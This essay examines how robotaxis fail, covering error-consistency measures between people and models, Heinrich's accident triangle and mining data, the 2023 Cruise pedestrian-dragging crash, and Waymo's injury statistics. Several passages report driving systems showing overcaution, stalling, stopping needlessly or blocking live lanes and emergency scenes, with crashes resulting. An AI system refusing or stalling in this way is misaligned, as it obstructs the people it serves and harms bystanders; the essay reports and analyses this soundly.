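Cars that hesitate cause similar confusion at four-way stops. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes self-driving cars he filmed in the United States. They were slow to set off, sometimes went at the same moment as another car, and then stopped again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses, adds, "Stopping is not always the safe option." She argues that a vehicle should go promptly when people make room for it.

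Other road users also misread stalled robotaxis. In a comment included in Nordhoff's study, a San Francisco resident described drivers honking at a car blocking an intersection because they did not realise it was driverless. In January 2023 six Cruise cars stopped at an intersection for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road. People "didn't know what to do", according to a tweet reproduced by Fortune (2023). A driver behind a stopped car can usually see whether the person at the wheel is looking at a phone, waiting for someone or in trouble, but when the seat is empty there is no such clue to how long the wait will last.

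People tend to work around the machine. In April 2024, drivers stuck behind six Waymos at a San Francisco freeway ramp got out and moved traffic cones so they could pass, according to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) similarly found that delivery robots got along busy streets because people made way for them. A stuck human driver could ask for this kind of help, or at least respond when somebody offered it.

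The videos can't show how often such misunderstandings happen. Brown's team closely examined a small amount of footage, enthusiasts probably upload their more eventful rides, and the 2023 study predates much of Waymo's current software. But San Francisco's firefighters independently reported cars that ignored or misread hand signals, and Waymo recalled its fleet over a related fault in November 2026. The best-supported difference between robotaxis and human drivers is that robotaxis make poorer use of help from bystanders.

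### Hard manoeuvres and easy ones

A Waymo can be very good at driving close to other cars, which human drivers find frightening. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes a San Francisco passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, who says the cars "get closer to a car than a human driver would". Yet Brown recalls driverless cars in the same city stopping and blocking traffic because of fog, which is extremely common there.

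This combination looks odd because people judge how hard a task is by how hard it is for them. Lidar can easily measure a gap to within a few centimetres, which is hard for a person. A person can easily tell that a man waving his arms wants the car to back up, but no sensor measures what he wants. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who pointed out in the 1980s that computers easily do many things adults find hard but perform poorly at things a small child can do.

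*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that three of eight autopilots sometimes failed to move when they needed to change lanes, and classes this as irrational overcaution. Human skill is uneven too, and many experienced drivers scrape pillars in parking garages. But a human driving test relies on skills going together. An examiner who watches someone merge, park and turn left for half an hour assumes that the person can also recognise wet concrete. That assumption is much less safe for a robotaxi, even one that performs the same manoeuvres well.

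### Whether AI mistakes are a different kind of mistake

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI errors stand out for their "weirdness" rather than their frequency or severity. Human mistakes mostly occur at the edges of a person's knowledge. They cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They vary with tiredness and distraction, and people who don't know something often say so. Society has built safeguards around these patterns. For example, casinos rotate dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on before surgery.

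Schneier and Sanders argue that large language models don't follow the pattern of human error. A model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, and it will sound equally confident either way.

Robotaxis fit this description only in part. Their failures cluster around closed lanes, emergency scenes and crowds. The cars also signal for help when their software has low confidence, which human drivers rarely do. But robotaxis don't get tired, and their errors change with a software release or a lost connection. The Waymos that drove between cones into closed lanes also fit the description well, because they kept going as if the road were open.

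Schneier and Sanders concede that some odd AI behavior is more like human behavior than it seems. Slightly rewording a question can completely change a language model's answer, and pollsters know that the same happens with people. The autopilots that failed on rotated test images were similarly sensitive, though the similarity to people is weaker in driving.

Their practical argument is stronger. Many road safety measures exist because of human weaknesses. Rumble strips wake drowsy drivers and speed cameras deter impatient ones, but neither helps with a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a language model the same question many times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, a method that would annoy a person. Engineers can do something similar with a driving system by replaying one scene from many angles and checking that the car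 makes the same choice.

### Oddities that engineers chose

Much of the strange behaviour comes from engineers' decisions, such as having a car stop when its software is unsure and honk when another car reverses towards it. A robotaxi that follows such a policy has not made an error of its own, any more than a bus driver who refuses to let passengers off between stops.

Waymo had made its cars less cautious by late 2025, which suggests that their earlier caution was a choice. That December, Bindley reported in The Wall Street Journal that Waymos, long known as the most polite drivers in San Francisco, had begun to drive like impatient people. A woman saw two of them zigzag between lanes in a tunnel. At a four-way stop, another accelerated along with the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. In September, police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn.

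Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. Drivers should not cross the line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, so a person would go around the truck. Ludwick said that Waymos now did the same. The cars' behavior then matches a human driver's, although Waymo's staff worked out what the two rules are for.

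The cars' faults also became more like those of human drivers. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was past the front of the car. A resident had heard of one rolling slowly through a stop, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and the change was incomplete. In the 2026 video of 23 Waymos queuing on Brannan Street, a double line apparently still held the cars back.

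The design-choice objection explains hesitation and needless stops well, but not every failure. Nobody at Cruise chose to have a car drive into wet concrete, and making a Waymo more assertive would not help it recognise a row of cones. Some cases fall in between, such as the honking in the parking lot, which resulted from a human planning error that the cars repeated every night.

### Measuring whether errors are shared

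It is hard to settle the question with single cases, because for almost any robotaxi failure somebody can find a person who did something similar. Vision scientists have a more systematic method. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which shows whether two decision makers tend to go wrong on the same cases. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa, or κ:

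κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two drivers agree about a situation if both handle it correctly or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of situations and both wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree in 0.90 of situations, κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. For 100 situations, that compares with the extremes as follows:

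| Errors of the two drivers | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly shared | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Identical | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Every driver in the table makes ten errors, so their error rates would not reveal any difference. For equally accurate pairs like these, a κ of 0.44 would result if one driver copied the other 44 percent of the time and otherwise acted independently (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*).

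Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and image-recognition networks make errors on the same pictures. They measured the overlap with κ, which is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce and 1 when it is complete. In one test, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and people saw it for a fifth of a second. κ averaged 0.33 between people, but was 0.07 between people and a standard network and 0.71 between that network and one of a quite different design. If driving software behaves similarly, robotaxis from rival companies could share errors even though the companies write their software separately.

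Newer models are much more accurate, but their errors have not become much more like people's. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on pictures with artificial distortions, such as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs. The best models matched or beat the best people. Yet κ, which measures how much the errors of models and people overlap beyond chance, ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models.

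Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, narrowed the gap by blurring the pictures before giving them to a model. This raised the model's κ with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. The researchers think blurring works because the human eye and early visual processing also lose fine detail when a picture appears so briefly. The model's accuracy fell from 78 to 72 percent, the human average.

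Part of the apparent difference in thinking was therefore a difference in eyesight. Robotaxis' senses differ much more from people's, because robotaxis have lidar and radar and can look in all directions at once. Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine with better than human accuracy must use features that people don't use, so its errors should generally differ from human errors. Engineers could perhaps make a robotaxi's errors more human by degrading its sensors, but that would be undesirable.

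People and models also make different errors in tasks that take longer than a glance. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, people and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both answered about 82 percent of the questions correctly, but κ was only 0.24. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025) examined 25 errors by people and 25 by a model, and classed nine of the model's errors as "unnatural" but none of the people's. If both were equally prone to such errors, the chance of all nine being the model's would be less than 1 in 1,000. However, the category favours people, because an unnatural error is more or less one that people don't make. The term "alien error" has the same weakness. Error consistency avoids it by comparing only which cases each side gets wrong.

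### No figure for driving yet

Nobody appears to have published the error consistency between a robotaxi and human drivers. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) comes fairly close. It tests vision-language models on 500 images of road scenes in Bangladesh. In one image every model reported a hazard although there was no major threat, and in another the models focused on a conspicuous rickshaw instead of a vulnerable pedestrian. But the researchers have not yet measured how well people agree with each other on these images, so it is unclear how unusual the models' errors are.

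Measuring κ for driving is difficult because good drivers make few errors. If one driver makes none, κ is zero whatever the other does. Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can go. If a person errs in ten situations out of 100 and a robotaxi errs in only one, κ is just 0.17 even when the person also made the robotaxi's error. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that large differences in accuracy at least partly explain the low κ values that earlier researchers found between people and models.

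Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each participant, hard enough that participants are right about 75 percent of the time and never more than 90 percent. A driving study would need about 1,000 hard scenes in a simulator, with several people and the software driving through the same ones. Many of the scenes should come from human crashes, because using only robotaxi failures would make the cars look stranger than they are. The researchers would also have to decide what counts as an error, which is harder than with a picture of a cat. Waiting 20 seconds behind a van may be right on an empty street but wrong if it blocks an ambulance. Human drivers would disagree about some of these scenes too, so the researchers would need κ between people as a baseline before calling a robotaxi's choices alien.

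## Whether harmless failures predict harmful ones

Even if a robotaxi's errors turn out to be unlike a person's, they may never hurt anyone. Part of the case for studying harmless failures is that they may give warning of worse ones. The argument goes like this:

1. Harmless and harmful failures have the same causes.
2. Harmless failures are much more common.
3. So engineers can find the causes by studying harmless failures, and remove them before anyone gets hurt.

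Robotaxis clearly have more harmless failures than harmful ones. It is harder to establish that the two kinds of failure share causes, and safety researchers have argued about this for decades, mostly with data from factories and mines.

### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that harmless failures predict harmful ones comes from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause, and that minor injuries therefore held "the most valuable clues".

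Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, found that Heinrich's claim about a single cause appears only in the first edition. Later editions call the 330 accidents "similar", and then say that they all involve the same person, but Heinrich never explained the changes. Nobody has been able to find his original data. He also counted any injury reported to an insurer as major, so most of the injuries at the top of the triangle are not deaths or broken bones. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor and who, by Heinrich's ratio, would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

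Accident statistics often do have this shape. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) reports it for the European Union. But the shape doesn't show that the accidents at the bottom and the top have the same causes. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has two unrelated types of failure:

| Type of failure | Failures per year | Chance that one injures somebody | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless stop | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
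| Entry into a closed lane | 100 | 1 in 25 | 4 |

These invented figures also make a triangle, with 10,100 failures at the bottom and five injuries at the top. If the company halves the needless stops, it removes half of all failures but only a tenth of the injuries. If it halves the closed-lane entries, the total number of failures hardly changes, but injuries fall by 40 percent.

Heinrich's critics say something similar happens in industry. Manuele cites insurance figures from 1999 to 2003 in which the percentage fall in claims above $50,000 was only about a fifth of the fall in claims below $2,000. *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (Krause, 2010) reports a study for seven large companies, including Shell and ExxonMobil, which found that about 80 percent of the less serious injuries had little potential to be serious. Krause's firm had a commercial interest in the result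 because it was developing a prevention programme based on this idea.

Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes Michael Taubitz, global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s. His team noticed that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to the ones that caused sprains, but Heinrich's triangle made it hard to convince senior managers of this. Bob LoMastro, a safety trainer, replies that the critics take the triangle's numbers too literally. He thinks most big accidents follow missed chances to correct a hazard. Both views can be true, because a serious accident can have warning signs even if most minor accidents are not among them.

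### What the mines show

American mines are a good place to test the argument because they must report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and explosions, even when nobody is hurt. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next.

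Each additional near miss was associated with 8 percent higher odds of a death. Part of this was due to size, since mines with more workers have more incidents of every kind. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked and other types of incident, the increase was 2 percent per near miss, which was still statistically significant. The number of injuries that kept somebody off work no longer predicted deaths. But mines that had lost more than 100 working days to injuries had 2.7 times the odds of a death in the following year as mines of similar size that had lost none.

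Near misses, which hurt nobody, predicted deaths, while many injuries did not. A possible explanation is that about 75 percent of the near misses were falls of rock from the roof or the face, which is the wall that miners dig into. A rock fall that kills someone may differ from a harmless one only in where people were standing. A sprained ankle is a different kind of event, so a large number of them may not indicate a higher risk of death.

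Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio between minor and fatal incidents, and would not say how much deaths would fall if a mine had fewer minor incidents. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) used data from the same regulator and also found that less severe incidents can predict deaths at a mine, with "significant nuances and caveats". The evidence supports a weaker version of Heinrich's claim, in which a harmless event is a warning if it could have caused harm with worse luck.

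### Why near misses reassure people

People often treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants read about an unmanned space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck, and then judged its manager. The manager made the same decisions in every version, and participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one.

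In another experiment, participants decided whether an imaginary Mars rover should drive on through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through such weather before were more likely to keep it going, although everyone was told the same chance of damage. They seem to have treated earlier luck as evidence that the risk was acceptable.

In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that near misses instead made people more cautious when they came with a clear sign of how close the damage had been. A video of a robotaxi stuck in wet concrete gives no such sign, and most people who see it probably find it funny.

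An outcome without injuries is some evidence of safety, but often less than it seems. Waymo's filings from 2026 describe at least 24 entries into closed freeway lanes, none of which hurt anyone. If each entry independently had a 12 percent chance of injuring somebody, the chance that all 24 would be harmless would still be about 5 percent. The record therefore can't rule out a risk of around one in eight per entry. The evidence is weaker still because many of the entries were probably not independent.

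### A test for harmless failures

The mining results suggest that a harmless robotaxi failure is a warning if it both shares a mechanism with a failure that could injure someone and was harmless only because of speed, timing or an empty car. This test is similar to Krause's idea of a "precursor", a high-risk situation that could reasonably lead to a serious injury if it continues.

The mechanism has to be defined fairly specifically, because "the software got it wrong" describes any two robotaxi failures. A practical check is whether fixing the harmless failure would also have prevented the harmful one. For example, software that recognises closed lanes would keep a Waymo out of an empty work zone, and also out of one where a worker is standing.

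Harmless failures are least likely to reveal the most dangerous faults, because a fault that often injures people tends to cause few harmless failures before the first injury. If a failure injures someone with probability p each time it happens, the average number of harmless cases before the first injury is (1 − p)/p. That average is 99 for a failure that injures someone once in 100 times, but only 1 for a failure that injures someone half the time. In the second case, there is a 50% chance that no harmless case comes before the first injury.

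### The crash of October 2, 2023

Cruise's worst crash is a hard case for judging whether harmless failures predict harmful ones. Philip Koopman reconstructs the crash in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, using an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A woman then walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against her signal, and passed in front of the Cruise car first. The software predicted that she would clear its path in time, so the car sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 miles per hour while she was still ahead of it. She stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour without braking, and she ended up in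 the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car then made a series of errors:

1. The software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, but it did not consider that they might collide. It lost track of her during the impact.
2. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software detected something in the way 0.41 seconds before the collision and treated it as a possible pedestrian. But the car had slowed by only 0.5 miles per hour when it struck her at 18.6. According to Koopman, there was just enough distance to stop if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.
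3. The car braked hard and came to a stop with the woman underneath. It had run over her from the front, but the software classified the crash as a side impact.
4. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact. The car sent a request for remote help but did not wait for an answer. It began moving again about 0.05 seconds after it had stopped.
5. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her 20 feet. Her body caused a wheel to slip, and the software reacted to the slip by bringing the car gradually to a halt. A side camera had part of her legs in view the whole time, but the software did not recognise them.

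She survived with severe injuries. The investigators said nobody would expect a human driver to keep going, especially after feeling the bump. That makes the dragging an alien error, although a human driver caused the first collision.

Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because it was well under way before they could have responded to the first video clip. A rule requiring the car to wait for them after hitting a person would have prevented it.

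### Whether earlier failures pointed to the crash

Cruise's many stalls were not a direct warning, because this car made the opposite error and moved when it should have stayed still. Fixing the stalls would not have helped the woman, and it may even have contributed to her injuries. Koopman suggests that Cruise might have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to public criticism of cars blocking lanes. This is a guess, because the published version of the investigation gives no reason for the rule beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. If he is right, Cruise learned from the harmless failures, but its response made a rarer and much worse failure possible.

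An incident from that March looks more relevant, because the two Cruise cars that caught a fallen trolley wire on Clay Street also kept driving while they dragged something, and stopped only when the resistance became too strong. Software that detected unexpected drag and stopped the car at once might have shortened both events. The wire was on the roof and the woman was under the car, so the software faults may have been quite different. But an engineer who asked what else a Cruise car could drag without detecting it might have considered a person.

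Cruise's staff apparently did not expect such a case. When they first analyzed the crash, they called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", according to the investigation. Koopman replies that a car knocking a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. Engineers can look for such dangers through hazard analysis, working out in advance what could go wrong and how bad it would be. Hazard analysis doesn't depend on harmless failures happening first, so it is especially useful for faults that injure someone almost every time.

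The stalls and the dragging did share a cause in Cruise's decision to run its cars without safety drivers while it was still developing the technology. Koopman thinks a person at the wheel would probably have prevented the dragging and could also have cleared many of the blocked lanes and fire scenes. On this view, the stalls showed that Cruise's cars still needed a person on the spot, though they did not show what the most serious consequence would be.

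It is unclear how much Cruise knew beforehand. Cruise paid for the investigation, which did not cover the company's list of unresolved hazards. The investigators did not interview regulators or analyse the remote assistance logs in detail. After the crash, Cruise kept its cars on the road and cited its overall safety record. Its first two crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, so an outside engineer relying on them would have missed the most important part of the crash.

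A later Waymo injury involved the opposite error. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale got out of a Waymo moving at 35 miles per hour. The car braked hard, ran over the teenager's foot at four miles per hour and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) suggests that Waymo may have made its software more cautious about moving after a crash because of what happened at Cruise. A fixed rule to move or to stay put will sometimes be wrong, because the right choice depends on where the injured person is.

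### Concrete, floods, stalls and horns

The same test gives different answers for other failures:

| Harmless failure | Harm it might warn of | Would one repair prevent both? | Why nobody got hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drives into wet concrete | Driving into an open trench or a road crew | Perhaps, if the software learns to recognise the work site | Empty car, shallow concrete |
| Waymo drives into floodwater | A passenger drowns | Yes | Empty car |
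| Waymos enter closed freeway lanes | A car hits a worker | Yes | Probably timing |
| Robotaxi stops in a live lane | Other drivers crash while avoiding it | Yes | Low speed, or timing |
| Waymos honk at each other in a depot | None known | No | A horn does not hit anyone |

The Cruise robotaxi's failure with wet concrete in 2023 was only a limited warning about floods. Cruise's software probably failed to recognise the concrete, whereas Waymo's detected the water, so teaching a car to recognise wet concrete would not have kept the Waymo out of the flood. The concrete case is better evidence that robotaxis can misjudge road surfaces in general. That is useful for planning tests but too vague to predict a particular accident.

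Stopping in a live lane has already led to injuries. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. There was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right lane. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove around it safely, and up to that point it would have looked like another harmless stall. A fifth vehicle, a Honda, hit a pickup truck while trying to get around the Waymo. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two of its passengers complained of back pain.

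A mass stall can become harmful in the same way. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026, cars from the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways, which seems to have caused several crashes.

The honking has not led to anything worse so far, and it is hard to see how it could, except through the effects of lost sleep. Both the honking and the 2025 blackout showed that cars need to be tested in groups, but no change to the horn would have shortened the queue for remote assistance during the blackout.

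### Fewer injuries than human drivers

Waymo's cars fail in odd ways but don't injure many people, which suggests that odd failures aren't a sign of a generally dangerous driver. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

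Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records in the same areas. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo's researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. Still, the company chose the method and has a strong interest in the outcome.

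The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared robotaxis with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of hundreds of robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The judgement was subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the robotaxis. They could not calculate a rate for Cruise because it did not publish its mileage in enough detail, so the results do not show whether Cruise's cars were safe.

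Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars later drove into closed lanes. They also use an average of all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because fewer people are there to be hurt in a crash. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 31 of the 64 Waymos in reportable crashes were empty. If those crashes had involved injuries as often as the ones with people on board, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74 percent instead of 81 percent.

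Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a reliable one. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were half that, the expected number would be three, and chance could easily hide the difference.

Waymo's figures also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. The truck that fell from US 101 would not count, even if the figures included freeways. An ambulance that arrived late because a robotaxi was in the way would not count either. This gap matters because the typical harmless failure is blocking the road, and any harm it does may fall entirely on other people. A few such cases would offset only a small fraction of the more than 800 injury crashes avoided, but nobody has a reliable count of how many there are.

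### How a fleet can be odder and safer at once

Robotaxis can fail in strange ways and still injure fewer people than human drivers do, because the strange failures make up a small part of the total risk. If half of Waymo's injury crashes came from errors no human driver would make, those errors would add about 0.3 injury crashes per million miles. Avoiding ordinary human errors such as speeding and drunk driving would still have removed about 3.4.

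Most odd failures happen at low speed or while the car is standing still. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, across all the companies, 14 percent of those with a stationary robotaxi were serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police, compared with 43 percent of those at 11 to 24 miles per hour. A car that stops whenever its software has low confidence will therefore have more failures that people notice, but probably fewer that injure them.

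If California's rate of 4.9 remote assistance stops per thousand miles is typical, Waymo's cars make about 7,300 such stops for each injury crash of any kind. Even if every injury crash had started with one of these stops, only about one stop in 7,300 would have led to a crash. The real share is much lower, since most of the crashes had other causes. The total number of stops is therefore a poor measure of danger, although a stop on a freeway may be thousands of times riskier than one on a side street.

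Harmless failures seem to predict the kind of crash a robotaxi will contribute to better than the number of crashes it will have. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was injured or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Human drivers seem to have caused most of the 78. Where a Waymo may have contributed, the problem was almost always too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place or for too long. The review relies on reports that Waymo wrote, and there were few crashes to which a Waymo may have contributed. But it suggests that needless stops, the failure people complain about most, also cause much of the harm that still results from Waymo's own mistakes.

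### What other AI systems might learn

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, has argued that the lessons of self-driving cars apply to other kinds of AI. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), published in the summer before Cruise's crash, she draws five lessons. Automation replaces human errors in operating a machine with human errors in writing its code. AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. Estimating probabilities is not the same as using judgement in an uncertain situation. Maintaining an AI system is as important as building it. AI also affects the system around it, as when a car that stops for safety blocks a street. Cummings compares driving software with language models because both make statistical guesses without understanding the situation as a person would.

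The school bus failures show why maintenance matters, since a routine software release made an existing fault much worse. The 2025 blackout shows how a cautious rule that works for one car can overload support staff when hundreds of cars follow it. Cummings's point about unpredictable failures is only partly right. Waymo apparently did not foresee the honking, but engineers could have foreseen a closed lane or a pedestrian under a car. Coding errors have replaced some driving errors, as Cummings says, but Waymo's injury figures suggest that the new errors hurt far fewer people than the old ones.

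It is less certain how much of this applies to a chatbot or a program that reads medical scans. By the repair test, very little does, because better recognition of traffic cones would not correct a wrong diagnosis. Working practices carry over more easily. For example, a hospital can test how an update interacts with older rules, or plan for its software stopping and requesting help in many cases at once.

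Robotaxi failures are also unusually easy to learn from. They happen on public streets in front of witnesses, the cars' sensors record them, and companies must report many crashes. A person who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong, and usually nobody has to report it. A lack of known failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a robotaxi fleet.
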